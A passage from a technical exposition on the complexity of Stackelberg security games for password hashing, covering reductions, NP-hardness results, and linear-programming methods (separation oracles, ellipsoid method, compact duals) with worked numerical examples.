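Specialised methods for differences of convex functions can also stop short of the best answer. *A Perturbed DCA for Computing d-Stationary Points of Nonsmooth DC Programs* (2026) considers minimising a convex function minus the maximum of several other convex functions. Its algorithm looks for d-stationary points, from which no direction gives an immediate improvement. The server could use a method of this family by fixing B* and treating constraint 5 as a set of limits on differences of convex functions.

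In the game with 202 passwords and B* fixed at 2, q₁ must be either at most 2/3 or at least 5/6. Between those values, the attacker would stop after one guess. A method that starts at q₁ = 1 and moves only through allowed points can lower the loss from 80% to 67%, but it has to stop at 5/6 and can't reach the values up to 2/3, where the loss is 60%.

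## What is proved about the difficulty of such games, and what is not

A local search can get stuck in the password game, but another method might still find the best q and k quickly. Blocki and Datta explain the lack of a known polynomial-time algorithm by noting that the problem reduces to a non-convex one. That reduction does not show that the game is hard. They do not claim that it does, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

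### The direction of a reduction

Reducing problem A to problem B means translating every instance of A into an instance of B, so that a fast method for B would also solve A. A is therefore at most as hard as B. Non-convex optimisation includes some very hard problems, so we learn little about how hard the password game is by translating it into a non-convex problem. Easy problems can be translated this way too. For example, finding the smaller of two numbers a and b is the same as minimising ax + b(1 − x) when x may only be 0 or 1. This problem is non-convex because 1/2, the average of the two allowed values, is not allowed.

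To prove NP-hardness, one must translate in the opposite direction, turning each instance of a known NP-hard problem into a game whose equilibrium gives the answer to that instance.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this kind. The defender has a limited budget for placing sensors on the links of a network, and the attacker chooses routes to valuable targets. The proof encodes the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a budget. Suppose the budget is 5 and three items have costs of 2, 3 and 4 and values of 3, 4 and 5. Each item becomes a target at the end of its own link. A sensor on that link costs as much as the item and catches an intruder half the time.

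The attacker gains 1 from an undetected intrusion and loses 1/4 from a detected one. Attacking a link with a sensor still gains the attacker 3/8 on average, so the attacker always attacks every target. The defender loses the item's value when an intruder gets through and gains the same amount when the sensor catches one. The defender's expected loss is therefore zero on a link with a sensor and the item's full value on a link without one. The best plan puts sensors on the links for the first two items, which uses the whole budget and leaves an expected loss of 5. These are also the items to pack in the knapsack. Randomising cannot improve on this plan, because the attacker's reply never changes.

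An algorithm that solved every such game quickly would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly. A similar proof for the password game would have to translate the items into password probabilities and running-time values so that we could tell from the best q which items to pack.

### One linear program for each reply

In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the method that solves one linear program for each possible reply. Conitzer explains that it finds the best commitment in polynomial time if the game is small enough to write out as a table.

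For the two-by-two game, with u and d as the probabilities of the rows U and D, the two programs are as follows.

| Assumed reply | Leader maximises | Condition for the reply | Best mixture | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | u | u ≥ d | u = 1, d = 0 | 1 |
| R | 3u + 2d | d ≥ u | u = d = 1/2 | 2.5 |

The leader then picks the better result. In a larger game, some actions may never be a best reply, so their programs have no solution and the leader ignores them.

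For a fixed k, the password game has the same form. The rows of its table are the m running-time values, and each column is an ordered list of the guesses the attacker will make before giving up. Against any one list, the chance of success and the expected cost are both weighted sums of q₁ to qₘ. The server could therefore solve a linear program for each list, with the cap as an extra constraint.

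The difficulty is the number of possible lists of guesses. Two passwords and five values give ten possible guesses, and an attacker can arrange some or all of them in 9,864,101 ways, counting the empty list. For the RockYou file with m = 50, the number of lists has about six billion digits.

Most of these lists are never a best reply, because they are not in order of likelihood. With two passwords and five values, at most 42 orders are possible, and each allows 11 guess limits, from 0 to 10, so the server needs at most 462 programs. Each program is also small, because once the order is fixed, the server only has to check that the order is correct and that no other limit gives the attacker more profit.

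### Counting the orders of guesses

How many orders are possible in a larger game can be worked out from Blocki and Datta's definitions. The order of two guesses changes only where they are equally likely. For passwords i and j and values s and t, this happens where

pᵢqₛ = pⱼqₜ,

which is a flat boundary in the space of distributions. As the server numbers the values from most to least likely, two guesses can change places only if the less popular password goes with the more likely value. With n′ classes of equally likely passwords, the number of boundaries is therefore at most

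H = [m(m − 1)/2] × [n′(n′ − 1)/2].

The m probabilities must add up to 1, so the server can choose only m − 1 of them freely. By a standard result in geometry, H flat boundaries divide a space of m − 1 dimensions into at most

C(H, 0) + C(H, 1) + … + C(H, m − 1)

regions, where C(H, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the H boundaries. This sum is less than (m²n′²)^(m−1).

Each region has a single order of guesses. The attacker never stops partway through a block, so each region has only mn′ + 1 limits to consider. If m is fixed, the number of linear programs therefore grows no faster than a fixed power of n′. A computer can list the regions in polynomial time by adding the boundaries one at a time and checking which regions each new boundary cuts. So for any fixed m and k, the server can find the exact optimum in polynomial time.

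The game with 202 passwords from the previous section is a small case, with two values and three classes of passwords. These give three boundaries, at q₁ = 0.75, 0.995 and 0.998. The server therefore has to consider four orders and seven limits, or at most 28 programs. One of them gives the best distribution, q₁ = 2/3, which a local search from the uniform distribution does not find.

The method quickly becomes impractical for a real password file. The RockYou passwords fall into 2,040 classes, which gives these upper bounds:

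| Number of values m | Possible orders, at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 50 | about 10³⁹⁸ |

The true numbers are lower, because many boundaries coincide when the password counts are whole numbers. But the argument gives no reason to think they are low enough for a computer to check every case at m = 50.

The calculation narrows down what a hardness proof could look like. If k is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for every fixed m. Unless P = NP, which few researchers expect, a hardness proof for fixed k must therefore use games in which m grows without limit. For example, it could not keep m at 2 and rely on a complicated set of passwords.

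There is also an upper limit on the difficulty. For a fixed k, deciding whether the server can keep its loss at or below a given level is in NP. If it can, a q that achieves this serves as proof, because a computer can run the best-reply algorithm on that q and read off the loss. Such a q need not take long to write down, since one can always be found at a corner of a region with flat boundaries.

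### Difficulty on the defender's side

In many security games, the hard part is choosing among the defender's possible arrangements of guards. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) studies games in which the defender can protect certain sets of targets and the attacker strikes one target. Conitzer and Sandholm's method then requires solving only one linear program per target, but each program may have exponentially many variables, one for every arrangement of the guards.

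Xu proves that solving these games is as hard as a simpler task, which is to give every target a weight and find the permitted set of targets with the greatest total weight. For any given collection of permitted sets, a polynomial-time algorithm for the weights yields one for the games, and the reverse is also true. How hard the game is therefore depends on which sets the defender can protect:

- At Los Angeles airport, the defender can place a fixed number of checkpoints anywhere, so the task is to pick the largest weights.
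- When police from each station can cover only nearby targets, the task is to match officers to targets, which also has a fast algorithm.
- A federal air marshal protects several flights on one trip. Choosing trips that cover the greatest weight is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard.

The corresponding task is easy for a password server. If the server knew which guesses the attacker would make, it would only have to minimise a weighted sum of q₁ to qₘ under a few linear constraints. This would make the whole game easy for a fixed k if Xu's theorem applied, but the theorem is for attackers who choose a single target, and a password attacker chooses a list of guesses. Xu also leaves out games in which the attacker chooses a path through a network, because their payoffs do not fit the model.

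In one version of the network game that Lin and colleagues study, the attacker sees exactly where the sensors are. A shortest-path calculation then gives the attacker's best reply, so the defender can evaluate any placement quickly. But they show that finding the best placement is NP-hard, even if all sensors are perfect and cost the same.

Their proof encodes the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph contains r points that are all linked to one another. Each point becomes a target with M connections. Some lead to the targets that represent its neighbours, and the rest lead back to the attacker's starting point. To isolate a group of r targets, the defender needs M sensors for each target, minus two for every link within the group, because those links can stay open. Lin and colleagues set the budget at rM − r(r − 1) sensors, which is just enough if all r targets are linked to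 one another. In a graph of four points, for example, they set M to 9, so the budget for isolating three targets is 21 sensors, but three targets with only two links among them would need 23.

In the password game, too, it is easy to evaluate a given commitment, and the server must search for the best one. But for a fixed k, the server chooses m continuous probabilities, while the network defender chooses from an exponential number of discrete placements. Both the clique proof and the knapsack proof depend on those discrete placements.

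Lin and colleagues prove that finding the attacker's best reply is also NP-hard when the network defender randomises and the attacker knows only the probabilities. The attacker needs a route that does well on average across all the placements the defender might have chosen. A password attacker also faces a hidden random choice, but can find the best reply by sorting the guesses.

### Several types of attacker

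Uncertainty about the attacker can make an otherwise easy game hard. In the short note *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) considers a defender whose guards can each protect any one target. The attacker is one of several types, which value the targets differently, and the defender knows only how likely each type is.

Conitzer reports that he, Yuqian Li, Dmytro Korzhyk and Ronald Parr showed that computing the defender's best commitment is NP-hard, but the note does not include the proof. The method of Conitzer and Sandholm becomes impractical here because each type chooses its own target and the defender has to consider every combination of choices. With 20 targets and ten types, there are about ten trillion combinations.

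The open problem in the note's title is instead whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of this game when the attacker does not see the defender's commitment. Conitzer and colleagues have an algorithm that seems fast, but they cannot prove whether it always runs in polynomial time. According to a 2026 manuscript by ChatGPT-6 Astra, which the note cites, any equilibrium strategy for the defender can be paired with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker in typical games of this kind. The players therefore do not have to coordinate on one equilibrium, but this does not settle how long it takes to find one.

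For games written out as tables, by contrast, the best commitment can be computed in polynomial time, while researchers know of no polynomial-time algorithm for a Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr had already found a similar reversal in 2011 for games in which a single attacker strikes several targets at once. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a Nash equilibrium and proved that computing the best commitment is NP-hard.

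An answer to the open problem would not settle the difficulty of the password game, where the attacker sees q and k before guessing. The hardness result for several types does not carry over directly either, because Blocki and Datta assume a single value v for all attackers. An operator who considered several values of v would face several types, but they would behave much more alike than the types in Conitzer's game. All of them would guess in the same order, and an attacker with a higher v would never need to stop earlier than one with a lower v. There would therefore be far fewer combinations.

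### A hard game with easy replies

*Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2019) contains the closest parallel to the password game. Each player chooses a matching in the same graph, meaning a set of links that do not share an endpoint. The follower scores a point for every link the two matchings share. For the leader's score, a fixed rule first replaces each link in the follower's matching with another link, and the leader scores a point for every link that the result shares with the leader's own matching.

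Either player can compute a best reply in polynomial time. If the game were zero-sum, this would be enough to find the equilibrium in polynomial time. But Blum and colleagues prove that the best commitment is hard even to approximate. Unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, there is a fixed percentage of error that no polynomial-time algorithm can always stay below.

Their proof has two steps. They first show that the game is at least as hard as finding a matching that overlaps as much as possible with its own transformed version. They then connect that task to three-dimensional matching, a problem already known to be hard to approximate. (Their introduction describes the second step as a reduction to three-dimensional matching, but the proof needs a reduction from it.)

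The password game shares several of these features. The follower has exponentially many replies, and the best one is easy to compute. The zero-sum version is also much easier, since minimising the attacker's profit is a convex problem for a fixed k.

However, the leader in the matching game also has an exponential number of moves, and the replacement rule can make the two players' scores almost unrelated. In the password game, only the cost of guessing separates the players' interests. This makes it harder to encode an arbitrary problem in the game, but does not rule out a hardness proof.

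A game with many possible replies is not necessarily hard to solve. Blum and colleagues also study a game in which a tax agency taxes individual investments and can offer relief on particular packages of them. The taxpayer may have exponentially many packages to choose from, but the agency can still find its best commitment in polynomial time as long as it can quickly find the best package for any given set of returns on the individual investments.

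The table compares these games with the password game. The second column counts the leader's moves before any randomising.

| Game | Leader's moves | Follower's replies | Best reply to a mixture | Best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoints (Xu) | Exponentially many | One per target | Easy | Polynomial time |
| Air marshals (Xu) | Exponentially many | One per target | Easy | NP-hard |
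| Several attacker types (Conitzer) | Exponentially many | One target for each type | Easy | NP-hard |
| Network sensors (Lin and colleagues) | Exponentially many | Exponentially many | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Matchings (Blum and colleagues) | Exponentially many | Exponentially many | Easy | Hard even to approximate |
| Passwords with k fixed (Blocki and Datta) | m | Exponentially many | Easy | Polynomial time for fixed m, otherwise left open |

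In every game in the table with a hardness result, the leader has an exponential number of moves. The password server has only m, so a hardness proof would have to get its difficult choices from somewhere else. One possible source is a region in separate pieces, as in the game with 202 passwords. A proof could use the choice between two pieces to represent packing an item or leaving it out. The server would have to be able to make many such choices independently, which would be difficult to arrange because all the probabilities must add up to 1 and the attacker's single guess limit depends on all of them.

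## Fixing the attacker's budget to obtain a linear program

A profit-seeking attacker is hard to plan for because a small change in q can change how many guesses are worth making. Blocki and Datta therefore solve a related problem in which the attacker has a budget of B guesses per account and tries to crack as many passwords as possible, whatever the guesses cost. For any given B and k, the server can find the best q against this attacker in polynomial time.

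### Why a fixed limit makes the game zero-sum

Only the cost of guessing keeps the original game from being zero-sum. Once B is fixed, that cost no longer affects the attacker's choice. The attacker picks the B guesses with the highest total probability, F_B(q), and the server picks q to minimize F_B(q), so the game becomes zero-sum.

For a fixed k, the server's problem is convex because F_B is convex in q and the distributions that the cap allows form a convex set. The three distributions from the one-password game, where the middle one is the average of the other two, show the difference.

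| Distribution q | Cracked by a profit-seeking attacker, v = 1.4 | Cracked with B = 1 | Cracked with B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.58, 0.40, 0.02) | 0% | 58% | 98% |
| (0.69, 0.25, 0.06) | 100% | 69% | 94% |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 80% | 80% | 90% |

With a fixed limit, the loss at the midpoint equals the average of the losses at the two ends, and it no longer jumps to 100%. With several passwords, the loss at the midpoint can be lower than the average but never higher. In the table, the first distribution is the best of the three for B = 1 and the worst for B = 2, so a distribution chosen for one value of B can be a poor choice for another.

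In a zero-sum game, moving first neither helps nor hurts the server. Xu notes that the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria give each player the same payoff, which follows from the minimax theorem. Ties between the attacker's best responses don't matter either, because they all give the server the same payoff.

### Optimization Goal 2

Blocki and Datta call the new problem Optimization Goal 2. Its inputs are those of Goal 1, except that the limit B replaces the attacker's value v, and k is now an input instead of a variable. The server chooses q₁, …, qₘ and one more number, P, which stands for the share of passwords cracked. It minimises P subject to five constraints. Constraints 1 to 3 are the same as in Goal 1: q must be a probability distribution sorted from most to least likely, and the average login must stay within the cap. The other two are new:

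- Constraint 4: 0 ≤ P ≤ 1.
- Constraint 5: for every set S of B guesses, P is at least the sum of pᵢqₜ over the guesses (i, t) in S.

Constraint 5 replaces both the sorting and the best-reply condition that made Goal 1 non-convex. One of the sets S contains the B most likely guesses, so P cannot be lower than the attacker's best chance of success. No other constraint sets a higher lower bound on P, so minimising P makes it equal to that chance.

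Every constraint is linear because the pᵢ are known and k is fixed, so Goal 2 is a linear program. It has the standard form for a zero-sum game, which minimises an upper bound on the opponent's payoff from each action (von Stengel, 2022, *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*).

The difficulty is the number of sets. Two passwords and five values give ten guesses, from which an attacker with B = 2 can choose 45 different pairs. For the RockYou file with m = 50 and a limit of ten million guesses, the number of sets has about 23 million digits, so no computer could list these constraints.

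(Blocki and Datta are not consistent about the unit of B. In some passages it is a number of guesses, and in others an amount of work that buys B/k guesses, rounded down. The two versions give the same program once k is fixed. Here B is always a number of guesses.)

### Checking every constraint with one sort

A linear program with too many constraints to list can still be solved if it has a fast separation oracle. This is an algorithm that takes a proposed solution and either confirms that it meets every constraint or returns a constraint that it breaks.

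For Goal 2, Blocki and Datta's oracle takes a proposed q and P and proceeds as follows.

1. Check constraints 1 to 4 directly, and return any that fails.
2. Compute the probability pᵢqₜ of every guess.
3. Sort the guesses from most to least likely.
4. Add up the probabilities of the first B.
5. If the total is greater than P, return the constraint for this set of guesses. Otherwise, report that the solution meets every constraint.

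The last step covers every set of B guesses at once, because if P is at least as large as the highest total, it is at least as large as all the others. Sorting takes the most time, so the oracle runs in O(mn log mn) time.

The oracle can specify the constraint it returns by the number of values bᵢ that the attacker tries for each password i, instead of listing B separate guesses. These counts are enough because the attacker tries the most likely values for a password first. The constraint is then that P is at least the sum over all passwords of pᵢ(q₁ + … + q_bᵢ).

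Blocki and Datta shorten this further by grouping equally likely passwords into classes, as in the best-reply algorithm. The oracle then sorts mn′ blocks instead of mn guesses. Unlike the profit-seeking attacker in the best-reply algorithm, an attacker with a fixed budget may have to stop partway through a block. For example, suppose a class has three passwords, each with probability p, and the attacker uses seven guesses on it. The attacker tries the value 1 for all three passwords, then the value 2 for all three, and then the value 3 for one. The class therefore contributes p(3q₁ + 3q₂ + q₃) to the constraint.

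### From the oracle to a polynomial-time algorithm

Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver proved a theorem about separation oracles, which Xu restates. If the separation problem for a set bounded by linear constraints can be solved in polynomial time, so can any linear program over that set. The running time depends on the number of variables and the length of the numbers in the input, but not on the number of constraints.

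The proof uses the ellipsoid method, the algorithm behind Khachiyan's result on linear programs. Blocki and Datta treat it as a black box, but the idea is simple:

1. Start with a ball large enough to contain every allowed solution.
2. Give the centre of the ball to the oracle.
3. If the centre breaks a constraint, cut through the centre parallel to that constraint's boundary and discard the half that contains no allowed solution. If the centre is allowed, discard the half in which P is higher.
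4. Enclose the remaining half in a new ellipsoid, which is a stretched ball, and return to step 2 with its centre.

Each new ellipsoid is smaller than the last by at least a factor that depends only on the number of unknowns. The method stops when the remaining region is too small to contain a noticeably better solution.

Goal 2 has only m unknowns, namely P and all but one of the probabilities, since the last probability follows from the others. The number of steps therefore grows polynomially with m and L, the number of bits in the inputs. Each step calls the oracle once, which takes O(mn log mn) time. An algorithm can therefore solve Goal 2 in time polynomial in m, n and L, which is Blocki and Datta's Theorem 1.

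The ellipsoid method runs in polynomial time but can be slow. With N unknowns, the standard analysis guarantees only that each step divides the volume of the search region by e^(1/(2N+2)), a reduction of about 1% for N = 50. Halving the region's size in all 50 directions can therefore take about 3,500 steps, and each halving adds only one binary digit of precision. For real password files, Blocki and Datta instead used an ordinary linear program and added violated constraints one at a time.

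### A compact linear program

The server can also avoid the long list of constraints altogether, by rewriting the attacker's problem. Suppose for the moment that q is fixed. Let nᵢ be the number of passwords in class i, each with probability pᵢ, and let x_it be the number of guesses the attacker makes that combine a password from this class with the value t. The attacker wants to

maximise the sum of pᵢqₜ·x_it

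subject to two kinds of limit: the x_it add up to at most B, and each x_it is between 0 and nᵢ. This is a small linear program. The attacker solves it by filling the most likely blocks first, which is the same as taking the top B guesses.

Every linear program has a partner called its dual. If the original is a maximisation with upper limits, the dual is a minimisation with one variable for each limit. The strong duality theorem, which von Stengel presents along with its history, says that if both programs have allowed solutions, their best values are equal. Here the dual needs a variable θ for the budget and a variable s_it for the size of each block. It is to

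minimise B·θ + the sum of nᵢ·s_it

subject to θ + s_it ≥ pᵢqₜ for every block, with θ and all the s_it non-negative.

Part of the theorem is easy to check by hand. Any allowed θ and s_it give an upper bound on the attacker's success, because

sum of pᵢqₜ·x_it ≤ sum of (θ + s_it)·x_it ≤ B·θ + sum of nᵢ·s_it.

The first step uses the dual's constraints, and the second uses the attacker's limits. The bound is exact when θ is the probability of the B-th most likely guess and s_it is the amount by which pᵢqₜ exceeds θ, or zero if it does not. The term B·θ contributes θ for each of the top B guesses, and the s_it terms add each guess's excess over θ, so the total is F_B(q).

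Now let q vary again. In the original problem, the server minimises a maximum, and a linear program can express this only by listing everything the maximum ranges over. In the dual form, the server minimises over q a quantity that is itself a minimum over θ and the s_it. A single program can do both at once:

minimise B·θ + the sum of nᵢ·s_it
subject to s_it ≥ pᵢqₜ − θ for every class i and value t,
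with all variables non-negative and q meeting constraints 1 to 3 of Goal 2.

*Minimizing the sum of the k largest functions in linear time* (Ogryczak and Tamir, 2003) uses this formulation for problems such as placing a facility to minimize the total distance to its k farthest customers. Like the server's program, theirs has a single threshold and one excess variable per function. For n functions of d variables with p side constraints, it has n + d + 1 variables and 2n + p constraints. RockYou with m = 50 has 102,000 blocks, so the server's program has 102,051 variables and a little over 204,000 constraints, about half of which only require the s_it to be nonnegative. The budget B appears only as a coefficient, so increasing it does not make the program larger.

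The compact program has polynomial size, so any polynomial-time algorithm for linear programs can solve it, and Theorem 1 follows without a separation oracle. Ogryczak and Tamir also prove that, when the number of dimensions is fixed, the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of functions and side constraints. For a fixed m, the server could therefore solve Goal 2 in time proportional to the number of guesses, which is less than the oracle needs for a single sort. But because this result treats m as a constant, it does not guarantee a fast solution at m = 50.

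Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017) use the same identity for machine learning in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*. They train classifiers to minimise the average of the k largest errors on the training data, so that a few outliers matter less than they would if only the largest error counted. They point out that the sum of the k largest values is convex, but the k-th largest value alone generally is not, because it is the difference between two such sums. In the password game, F_B corresponds to the sum and r(B) to the single value. Goal 2 needs only F_B, while Goal 1, in Blocki and Datta's version, treats each r(j) as a variable.

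### Two passwords and two values

A small example illustrates both methods. Two thirds of users choose "123456" and the rest choose "iloveyou". The server uses two values, k is 3/4, the cap is 1, and nobody mistypes. The attacker makes two guesses.

The cap requires (3/4)(q₁ + 2q₂) ≤ 1. Since q₂ = 1 − q₁, this means q₁ must be at least 2/3. There are six ways to choose two of the four possible guesses, so constraint 5 stands for six inequalities.

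| The two guesses | P must be at least | At q = (1, 0) | At q = (2/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "123456" with 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Both passwords with 1 | q₁ | 1 | 0.667 |
| "123456" with 1, "iloveyou" with 2 | (2q₁ + q₂)/3 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| "123456" with 2, "iloveyou" with 1 | (q₁ + 2q₂)/3 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| Both passwords with 2 | q₂ | 0 | 0.333 |
| "iloveyou" with 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

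Suppose the server first ignores all six constraints. P can then be 0, and every allowed q is equally good, so a solver might return q = (1, 0). The oracle sorts the four guesses and finds that the top two are the two passwords with the value 1. Together these crack every account, so the oracle returns the constraint P ≥ q₁.

With this one constraint added, the server wants q₁ as small as the cap allows. The new solution is q = (2/3, 1/3) with P = 2/3. The four guesses now have probabilities of 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The top two add up to 6/9, which equals P, so the oracle accepts the solution. The server has found the optimum without using the other five inequalities. (A solver that happened to start from a different q might need a second constraint.)

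The compact program gives the same answer. The second most likely guess has probability 2/9, so θ is 2/9. Only the top guess exceeds this threshold, by 2/9, so the objective is 2 × 2/9 + 2/9 = 2/3.

The attacker can also guarantee this result without knowing q by trying both values for "123456". This cracks two thirds of the accounts whatever q is, so no choice of q can reduce the server's loss below two thirds. By the minimax theorem, the largest loss the attacker can force always equals the smallest upper bound on the loss that the server can guarantee, and in this example both are two thirds.

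The example shows no gain over an ordinary hash. Two guesses at 3/4 of a unit each take 1.5 units of work. With an ordinary hash that takes 1 unit per guess, the same work allows only one guess, which also cracks two thirds of the accounts.

### Making every attack unprofitable

For a fixed k, the server can also determine in polynomial time whether some q leaves the profit-seeking attacker with no profitable attack. Blocki and Datta do not discuss this test, but it follows from their formula for the attacker's utility.

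Take any ordered list of B guesses, and let g_j be the probability that the j-th guess is right. An attacker who follows the list can set aside k·B to pay for all of it. If the j-th guess succeeds, the attacker gains v and keeps the money for the B − j guesses that are no longer needed. The expected profit is therefore

(v + k(B − 1))·g₁ + (v + k(B − 2))·g₂ + … + v·g_B − k·B.

Each g_j is a product pᵢqₜ with a known pᵢ, so for any given list the profit is linear in q. Requiring it to be at most zero is a linear constraint. The server can deter every attack if some q meets this constraint for every list, as well as constraints 1 to 3. (At a profit of exactly zero, the usual convention on ties keeps the attacker away.)

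Even two passwords and two values give 64 lists, and the number grows exponentially. However, the best-reply algorithm already provides a separation oracle for the corresponding constraints. Given a proposed q, it finds the attacker's highest possible profit. If this is zero, no list is profitable. If it is positive, the list that earns it gives a violated constraint. The ellipsoid method can therefore solve the linear program in polynomial time.

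The test avoids the non-convexity of Goal 1 by fixing the attacker's reply in advance. Deterrence means that B* is 0, and U(0) is always zero, so the best-reply condition only requires the convex function U(B) to be at most zero for every B, instead of constraining a difference of two convex functions. For a fixed k, deciding whether the server can avoid losing any passwords is tractable, so any proof that Goal 1 is hard must concern how many passwords the server loses when it has to lose some.

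This test also has a compact version. The profit formula gives the first guess the largest weight and guesses further down the list smaller weights. Ogryczak and Tamir extend their linear program to sums weighted in this way, using a separate threshold for each position in the list. The extended program needs about (mn)² variables. For RockYou with m = 50 this is about 5 × 10¹⁷, so the oracle is the better choice for large files.

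In the two-value example, q₁ is at least 2/3, and the attacker tries "123456" with 1, then "iloveyou" with 1, then "123456" with 2, then "iloveyou" with 2. At q = (2/3, 1/3), the four possible limits compare as follows.

| Guess limit B | Chance of success | Expected cost | Unprofitable up to v = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/9 | 0.750 | 1.688 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1.167 | 1.750 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 1.417 | 1.594 |
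| 4 | 1 | 1.500 | 1.500 |

Each entry in the last column is the cost divided by the chance of success. The attacker stays away only if every limit is unprofitable, so this q deters attacks up to v = 1.5. Raising q₁ lowers all four entries, and the cap does not allow a lower q₁, so 1.5 is the highest v the server can deter with k = 3/4. With two values, no other k does better. An ordinary hash deters attacks only up to 4/3, and a uniform distribution over two values up to 13/9, or about 1.44.

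With k = 3/4, an attacker whose v is just above 1.5, such as 1.51, cracks every password whichever q the server picks. The budget-limited attacker with B = 2 cracked two thirds of the passwords under the same q, but a profit-seeking attacker in this game would never stop at that share.

A server can rarely deter an attacker from guessing real passwords, because the first guess alone is usually profitable. That guess wins v with probability p₁q₁ and costs k. No value of t has probability greater than q₁, so the average value of t is more than 1/(2q₁), and the cap therefore keeps k below 2q₁·C_max. The first guess is then profitable whenever v is at least 2·C_max/p₁, whatever q and k the server chooses. About 1% of RockYou users chose "123456", so a server with these users could not deter an attacker whose v was more than about 200 times C_max, and a $4 password would typically be worth four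 million times C_max.

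## Searching over budgets and checking the result against a profit-seeking attacker

Solving Goal 2 gives the best q for one guess limit B and one hash cost k. But an operator facing a profit-seeking attacker doesn't know which limit the attacker will choose or which k is best. Blocki and Datta therefore solve Goal 2 for many combinations of B and k, work out how a profit-seeking attacker would respond to the most promising results, and keep the one that lets the attacker crack the fewest passwords. Their Algorithm 3 solves the linear programs, and Algorithm 4 runs the search.

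### Adding constraints one at a time

For a given B and k, Algorithm 3 works as follows.

1. Write down constraints 1 to 4 of Goal 2 and leave out constraint 5, which has one inequality for every set of B guesses.
2. Solve this small linear program with an ordinary solver.
3. Give the resulting q and P to the separation oracle.
4. If the oracle finds a set of B guesses whose total probability exceeds P by more than a tolerance ε, add the inequality for that set and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

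This cutting-plane method always ends because there are finitely many sets of B guesses, but there are too many to give a useful limit on the running time. Blocki and Datta have no proof that the method runs in polynomial time, though it never needed more than 25 rounds in their tests.

Every round also gives a range for the optimum of Goal 2. The lower end is P, which cannot be higher than the optimum because the small program ignores most of the constraints. The upper end is the total that the oracle finds, F_B(q). This is the share that an attacker with B guesses would crack, and it cannot be lower than the optimum. In the two-value example, the range is 0 to 1 after the first round, and both ends are 2/3 after the second. When the method stops, the two ends differ by at most ε. Blocki and Datta set ε to 0.02, so an attacker with B guesses may crack up to two percentage points more against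 their q than against the best one.

The oracle stays fast because it sorts classes of equally likely passwords instead of individual passwords. RockYou has only 2,040 classes, mainly because about 11.9 million of its passwords have one user each and form a single class. This grouping loses no accuracy. Merging classes with nearly equal probabilities would shorten the list further but lose some accuracy, and Blocki and Datta did not need to.

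### Trying several budgets

Algorithm 4 takes the operator's estimate of v, a list of budgets and a list of hash costs.

1. Start with the uniform distribution and the highest k that the cap allows for it, and compute the share of passwords that a profit-seeking attacker would crack.
2. For the next budget B, run Algorithm 3 with every k in the list, and keep the q and k with the lowest P.
3. Compute the profit-seeking attacker's best reply to this q and k.
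4. If the attacker cracks no more passwords than under the best choice so far, keep this q and k instead.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list of budgets is finished.

Because of step 1, the result is never worse than the uniform distribution, as long as the estimates of v and the password probabilities are correct.

The one-password game shows why step 3 is necessary. Suppose again that t can be 1, 2 or 3, v is 1.4, the cap is 1.35, and k stays at 1. The best distribution is (0.75, 0.15, 0.10), under which the defender loses 75% of passwords. The linear programs for the three budgets give the following results.

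| Budget B | Solution q | Optimum of Goal 2 | Profit-seeking attacker's limit | Cracked by that attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.65, 0.35, 0) | 65% | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | (23/30, 7/60, 7/60) | 88.3% | 1 | 76.7% |
| 3 | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 100% | 3 | 100% |

At the true optimum the attacker makes one guess, but the program for B = 1 gives a bad distribution. That distribution makes the first guess as unlikely to succeed as the cap allows, but a second guess is then certain to succeed if the first fails. The program for B = 2 gives a much better distribution, even though the attacker stops after one guess against it.

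With B = 3, every allowed q has the same value, so the solver may return any of them. Against the q in the table, a profit-seeking attacker makes exactly three guesses, the number assumed in the program, and cracks everything. A match between the attacker's limit and B is therefore not evidence that q is optimal.

### Upper and lower bounds

The share cracked in step 3 is an upper bound on the equilibrium loss, because the equilibrium loss is the lowest over all allowed choices of q and k, and this share is the loss from one such choice. *A Branch-and-Cut Algorithm for Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization Problems* (2021) obtains upper bounds in the same way, by finding a solution and checking that the follower's part of it is a best reply. For passwords, the check must use the corrected best-reply algorithm, because the printed version can give too low a loss.

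Lower bounds usually come from a relaxation. In the strict sense, relaxing a minimisation problem means loosening or dropping constraints, so that every solution the original problem allowed is still allowed, at the same or a lower value. The optimum can then only fall or stay the same. *An Exact Solution Algorithm for the Bi-Level Optimization Problem* (2025) uses this principle to place charging stations for electric cars, dropping the drivers' own objective and keeping only the constraints on their routes.

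Dropping the attacker's objective from Goal 1 also gives a valid lower bound, but the bound is zero because the server could then choose B* = 0. *Improving Directions in Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization* (2025) describes such relaxations as weak in general. In a zero-sum problem, for example, dropping the follower's objective amounts to reversing it.

Goal 2 gives the attacker a different aim from Goal 1, so it is not strictly a relaxation of Goal 1. With the same q, the defender can lose more or fewer passwords under Goal 2 than under Goal 1. *Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs* (2024) makes a similar point about followers who must choose whole numbers. Letting the follower choose fractions makes the problem easier, but the resulting optimum is neither an upper nor a lower bound for the original problem.

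In the two-value example, the optimum of Goal 2 with B = 2 and k = 3/4 is 2/3. This is too high for any v up to 1.5, where the equilibrium loss is zero, and too low for any higher v, where the loss is 100%.

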